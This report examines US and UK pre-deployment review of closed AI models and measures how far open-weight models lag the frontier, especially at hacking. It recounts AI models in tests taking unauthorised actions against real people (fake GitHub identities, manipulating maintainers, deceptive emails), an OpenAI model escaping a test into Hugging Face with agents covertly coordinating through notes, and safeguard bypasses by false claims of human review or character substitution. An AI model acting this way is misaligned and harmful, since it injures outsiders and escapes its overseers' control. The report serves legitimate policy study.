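# Pre-deployment review of closed AI models as open-weight models improve

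## Closed models, open-weight models and the purpose of review

In pre-deployment review, a government body or another outside party tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what the model can do, especially in fields where its abilities could be dangerous, such as cyberattack or biology. They also try to defeat the model's safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop or detect misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and banning some of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it for the British government.

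Reviewers mostly look at models at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any released model has reached at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build those models and keep them on computers that they or their partners control. Models that anyone can download, alter and run are some months behind the frontier, and they keep improving. If an ability that worries reviewers in one of OpenAI's models soon appears in a model that anyone can download for free, it is fair to ask what purpose the review served.

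### Weights and openness

An AI model of this sort consists mostly of numbers, which engineers call weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, and they then hold what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Once a model has been trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given enough computing power, and can also change how it behaves by training it further on new examples, which is known as fine-tuning.

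The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests through a service run by the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers of closed models offer only a chat application, while others let outside programs send requests or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Some open-weight models come with training data and code, but most do not.

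That last difference is why "open-weight" and "open-source" are not synonyms, although journalists and developers often use them interchangeably. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition reserves "open-source" for systems that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. It also requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent one. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, partly because their licence restricts use and partly because Meta published the code for running them but not for training them.

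The missing data and code seriously hinder scientists who want to reproduce a model or trace the origin of a bias. They hinder misuse much less, because changing a model's behaviour requires only the weights. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese developers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

### Who controls a model after release

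An open-weight model can reach users by two routes, and the route greatly affects who can intervene. Many people use the model through a hosting company, which runs it on its own servers and sells access much as a closed developer does. Others run their own copy, on a machine they own or on rented servers.

| Form of access | Who can watch use | Who can change the safeguards | Who can withdraw the model |
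|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a service | The developer, and any partner that runs the service | The developer; customers only as far as a fine-tuning service allows | The developer, for all users at once |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The host; the developer only by arrangement with the host | The host, on its own service | The host, on its own service; all other copies stay in use |
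| Open-weight model that the user runs | The user | The user | The user, for that copy alone |

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hosting company knows which models its customers use, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. By default, though, the developer of an open-weight model sees none of the traffic on any of these routes. A host's rules also apply only to its own customers, and a customer it bans can download the same weights.

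Two OpenAI releases show why a closed model is easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that the company did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face. A platform can delete its own listing, which deters casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make people install it.

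The developer of a closed model can quickly cut off everyone's access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order to a developer could have disabled model weights that other people had already downloaded.

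Safeguards on open-weight models work little better than recall. Filters and monitoring sit outside the model, so a person who runs a private copy can leave them switched off. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can remove its effects, sometimes by accident when a user trains the model on harmless material. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this laborious. Removing or bypassing safeguards often takes little effort. AISI's mid-2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

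Developers still do not have complete control over closed models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) lists ways a developer can lose control: hacking, leaks, reverse engineering, and copies that customers such as government agencies run on their own premises. Users can also write prompts that get around a closed model's refusals, and customers have used fine-tuning services to weaken those refusals. But as long as the weights have not been leaked or stolen, a closed developer that discovers abuse has the advantage of being able to fix the safeguard for all users or close the account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

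### What open weights offer

People have good reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to a supplier. Developers can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting, uses that the large companies might never support. Customers can also build a product on one without the risk that a provider will alter or retire the model.

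Lower cost is another attraction of open-weight models. UK AISI compared the cost of long simulated attacks on a corporate network. Each run used 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes and that suppliers bill for. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI that got equally far into the network, was $46.

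Open weights also help independent researchers. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, including part of what UK AISI's Model Transparency team does. Outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safety, and they can attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use.

Security teams have found a more immediate use for open-weight models. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The episode, which Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, is evidence against the assumption that stricter safeguards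 always favour the defender.

The technology industry made these arguments at length in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies also signed. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous because it creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect, and that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'.

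Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while building a defence against it would take years. The two sides are partly talking about different fields, since a software company can often fix a flaw soon after a defender finds it, but there is no comparable fix for a population without a vaccine. Amodei concluded that each model, open or closed, should be judged by tests before release.

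### What review assumes

According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), the US government began to consider a review system in the spring of 2026, reportedly to give officials "first access" so that they could "get ahead" of models with strong cyber capabilities. Early knowledge has some value by itself, but it reduces misuse only if someone acts on it. The developer can delay the release, strengthen a filter, restrict a risky function to vetted customers, or watch for suspicious accounts. These measures all work on access to the model, and they depend on the developer under review controlling access to the capability.

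Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, found this assumption throughout an earlier set of safety protocols that some of them had helped to write. Many of those protocols are written for a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The observation carries some weight because Z.AI, which releases open-weight models near the frontier, helped write the framework.

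Suppose reviewers find that a closed model can break into common business software without expert help, and the developer responds by offering this capability only to established security firms. If no other model can do the same, the developer's decision determines who has the capability. But if an open-weight model of similar skill is available, an applicant the developer rejects can download that model, remove its refusals and use it unmonitored. The reviewers' finding is still accurate, but restricting access to the closed model achieves less.

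How much less depends on how similar the open-weight models are and how easily people can use them. The largest ones need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk at the frontier. They also describe how one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that ordinary users can run it without modifying it themselves. Similarity also varies by field. A model that matches the frontier of a few months ago at hacking may be far behind it in biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

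Governments have not settled whether one review procedure can serve both closed and open-weight models. The voluntary US framework of August 2026 covered only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A commentator in Tech Policy Press objected that capable open-weight models would reach the American market without independent review. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption, arguing that a single checkpoint for both would produce paperwork without equal protection. That may be right about the checkpoint, but it leaves open what protection the review of closed models provides when open-weight models catch up.

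### Marginal risk

Both sides of this dispute rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed it into a method for judging open-weight releases. An analyst names a specific threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the new model, and then asks what the model changes and how easily defenders could adapt. Releasing a model that recites facts about a pathogen, however alarming, adds almost no marginal risk if those facts are already on Wikipedia.

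OpenAI reasoned in this way before it released gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, compared the result with other available models and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this approach because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one, even though each looked acceptable at the time.

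Once an open-weight model offers a dangerous capability, releasing a closed model with the same capability adds little risk, so withholding it would help little. Releasing a closed model that is far more capable than any open-weight model still adds a great deal of risk.

### Two forms of the question

Freely downloadable models would make review of closed models pointless only if three conditions held. Open-weight models would have to match closed ones in the dangerous fields almost at once. The people whom a closed developer turns away would have to be able and willing to switch. Controlling access would also have to be the only purpose of review. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to saying that review would be pointless. He told Hall that he doubts American restrictions could prevent the spread of capable models, and asked, "What's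 the alternative?" His doubt does not establish the three conditions, and he was speaking of limits on access rather than testing.

The weak form of the argument is that review is less useful than it used to be. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the strongest closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A shrinking gap leaves defenders less time, though not necessarily none, and the value of a review depends on how long the gap lasts and what governments, companies and defenders do in that time.

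## How the review of closed models works

The American system for reviewing unreleased models grew out of voluntary promises. In 2023 Joe Biden's administration persuaded seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to commit to making sure their AI products were safe before release. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

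The same year, the government set up a testing body called the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the announcement as a sharp change for an administration that had until then favoured fast innovation without guardrails. The day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the White House to consider a mandatory review as well, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release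 Government Security Reviews* (2026).

The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after public release. NIST's notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The notice does not name the models or give results, and its count seems to combine tests done before and after release. CAISI is clearly an experienced tester, but the figure does not show how many models it tested early enough to influence a release.

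### What testers receive and look for

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, which is roughly what a user would get after bypassing every refusal. They can also test the model with its safeguards on to find out how hard those are to bypass. A tester who saw only the finished product might mistake a model that refuses to write an attack for one that is unable to.

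Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where officials can use material they could not show to a company's ordinary staff.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Testers may need to try many prompts, supply hacking tools or let the model work for longer. A strong result is good evidence of a capability, but a weak one is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have run out of time.

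UK AISI ran the simulated attacks on corporate networks described earlier and estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites that estimate. In July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks. The testers deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off important classifiers that detect misuse.

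Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. The institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

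OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, so some of these tests may have come after release. The tests still show that removing safeguards makes the test itself hazardous. They also revealed a tendency that a narrower test, without internet access, would probably have missed.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave American review a more formal structure. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of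 officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a win for the industry, but a minor one because the rest of the order was substantially the same.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 contains the provisions on review, which officials had 60 days to carry out. The Treasury leads the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Although CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by then, the order does not mention it and gives its parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

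Clause (a) directs officials to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biology capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would presumably fall below the threshold.

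The steps in clause (b) are voluntary. While the model is still in development, the company can ask the government whether the designation applies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The company can also work with officials to choose the partners, who receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that CISA should help to obtain such tools.

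The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The partners then have the model before the public does, and the order doesn't set how long this stage lasts. The public might therefore get a model well over a month after the government did. The 30 days are a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a company could comply by giving officials access for a single weekend.

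Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The company can refuse at every step and still release its model. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 leaves their other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to impose the licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

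### The August 2026 framework

Officials completed the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline and went through it with staff from about a dozen companies at the White House on August 4. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports more specifically that the relevant capabilities are cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. People familiar with the matter expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have models that qualify, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. They warned that a developer and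 the White House could interpret the definition differently.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what customers will use, but the developer may then learn of a serious problem only after setting a launch date, with little time left to fix it.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who accesses it, and "employees" have limited use of it. Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan takes them to be the developer's, which would keep the company from using an unreleased model freely while officials examine it. But the order's conditions on insider risk concern the government's access to the model, so the limits may apply to government staff instead. In that case, the company could keep using its model internally.

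Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted that it is unclear who the trusted partners will be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The British government did not answer Axios' questions. UK AISI therefore cannot count on the American framework for early access to new models.

### The exemption for open models

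The framework does not cover open models, and it explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. This reassures companies that publish weights but does not make clear whether they may volunteer a model for testing before release. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could.

Reports differ on whose models are exempt. Ramkumar described an exemption for open models made by US companies, as did *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models and did not distinguish American models from foreign ones. SmarterX, an AI education company, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models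 also appeared to be exempt.

These accounts probably describe the same rule. If only closed models can be covered models, the framework excludes every open-weight model, whatever its developer's nationality. One account may be narrower just because officials were negotiating with American companies. Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He added that the government was still separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

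Nationality may matter more for closed models. Ramkumar's sources referred to closed US models, while the definition Axios reported does not mention a country. It is unclear from these accounts whether the framework covers foreign companies with closed frontier models.

It is unclear whether the exemption still stood in December 2026. The direct reports of it date from early August. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were already telling companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models. The White House could have changed an unpublished document without telling the public.

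On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. The companies promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to stop their AI tools from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

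The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models. But neither of these reports indicates that the accord replaced the August framework or brought open-weight models into government testing. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body would move some of the checking from the government to the companies.

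### What testing has changed

A developer that receives a worrying result can delay the release, strengthen safeguards, or give defenders access before the public gets it. It can also do nothing, since the framework does not require it to act on the findings.

The clearest documented change was to Anthropic's safeguards. In earlier work with the company, CAISI's testers found that they could get past a model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. SecureWorld, which describes the case, does not date the tests, so they may have involved a model that was already public.

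Evidence that reviews have delayed releases is weaker. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI postponed its latest class of tools while the administration finished the framework. That delay came from unfinished rules, and there is no indication that a test had found something dangerous. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini mentions no changes to either model as a result.

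Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before making them available again. Because this happened after the models had been on the market, and under a legal order, it is better evidence of what export controls can force a company to do than of what voluntary testing achieves.

In none of these cases did a developer hold back a model because government testers had found a dangerous capability. Such cases may exist, since CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased and the results are secret. A company might also strengthen its safeguards because it expects a government test, and outsiders could not tell.

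### Limits of the process

These weaknesses would remain even if nobody published another open-weight model. Participation is voluntary, although companies may find it hard to refuse. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary arrangements with many participants could become a standard that others must follow in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Such pressure may be enough to make a company take part if it sells to the US government or fears displeasing it, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty when a developer is determined to launch first.

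A company handing over an unreleased model also has to trust officials to judge the model and not retaliate against its maker, and that trust is fragile. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. The government appointed Collin Burns to run it in 2026, but he lost the post after four days when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, a former employer. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

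Ropes & Gray points out that because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and the public cannot comment on it as they can on most federal standards. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that argument for the benchmark but told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

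More than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House in September 2026 to ask it to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need to see the framework while they consider their own rules for frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, stressed that officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Without the definitions or the results, outsiders cannot tell how demanding a test a reviewed model has passed.

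Thirty days may also be too short. Testers have to set up the model, learn how to get its best performance, investigate surprising results and repeat the tests after the developer makes changes. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues that capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for standard public tests that people can apply while a system is being built. Public tests would let more people share the work, although developers could prepare for them.

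Starting earlier would also help because companies use their models long before they release them. The framework calls for nearly finished versions, and the government's 30 days are tied to a planned release. Clause (b) lets developers consult officials about a model still in development but doesn't require them to. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen before release. According to an account that Nolan summarises, OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the agents used these notes to share partial attacks and divide up the work. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13. A review that began 30 days before release could have come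 too late to prevent any of them.

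## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Measurements from October to December 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The range is wide because the measured lag depends on which tasks researchers set, how they run the models and which dates they count from.

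The newest result compares the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi in October 2026 and published its weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. On one network, Doing Life, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to mean much. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that its July estimate, that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, had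 "broadly held".

On general ability, the same model came closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale, to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached it 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

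The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

### How test scores become months

Comparing models on a single test works badly over time. Models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test, and nobody runs every model on every new one. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In CAISI's version the pupils are AI models. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

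$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that make this formula best match the whole table of results. It can place two models on the same scale even if they took partly different tests, provided enough other results connect them.

CAISI's charts use larger units, chosen so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. With the ability A and the difficulty D in those units, the formula becomes

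$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(D-A)/400}}$$

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves 10% of the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points stronger has ten times those odds, 10 to 9, so it solves about 53%. Another 400 points raise the success rate to about 92%, and a further 400 add only seven percentage points. Two models of very different ability can therefore get almost the same score on an easy test.

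To measure an open model's lag in months, the analyst finds the earlier closed model with the same score and counts the months between the two releases. Models are released weeks or months apart and seldom score exactly the same, so matching them takes some judgement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), describes three methods: match the open model to the closed model scoring just above it, match it to the one scoring just below it, or draw a trend line through each group and measure the distance between the lines. The first method understates the lag and the second overstates it. Trend lines avoid both errors but can hide a sudden break in the trend.

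All these methods measure how long ago the best closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. Estimating how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier requires a forecast.

### General ability

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran the model on nine tests in five fields and fitted the ability scale to results from 16 tests and 35 models. DeepSeek's model came out level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The results on seven of the nine tests show how uneven the lag was:

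| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
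| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fitted ability, in points | All fields | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 Pro was 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times lower. By the formula, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Yet the two models scored within a few percentage points of each other on science questions and school mathematics. The gap was also uneven for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a broad knowledge exam, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

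GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, but this is nearly the same as comparing closed models with open ones, because the strongest closed models were American and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

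Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a shorter gap using a different method. Its Epoch Capabilities Index is also based on item response theory. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the group took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the frontier was no better than that model. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

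"No better" is a lenient standard. Epoch refitted the index on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them, so a model could pass while probably still being somewhat weaker. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months, much closer to CAISI's figures.

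Epoch gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed-model companies sometimes don't release their best models.

### Cyber ability

Hacking is the field the American review framework covers, so a lag measured there is more relevant to review than a general average. UK AISI's July 2026 analysis used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5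 million tokens per attempt.

On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

The second kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier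 even at release.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Still, a real intrusion is more like the network test than the short puzzles, and an attacker who needs to complete every step would have found GLM-5.2 further behind than its puzzle scores suggest.

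The lower price of open-weight models narrows the gap somewhat. A run on the network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. UK AISI's comparison held tokens constant, but an attacker with a fixed budget could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus. More runs help only if the model fails by chance, and are of little use if it cannot do a step at all. By December the cheap runs were also succeeding. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each completed attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

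Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. The GLM-5.2 results in the July analysis could not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result in December suggests that one open-weight model largely has, since Mythos 5 came out after those jumps.

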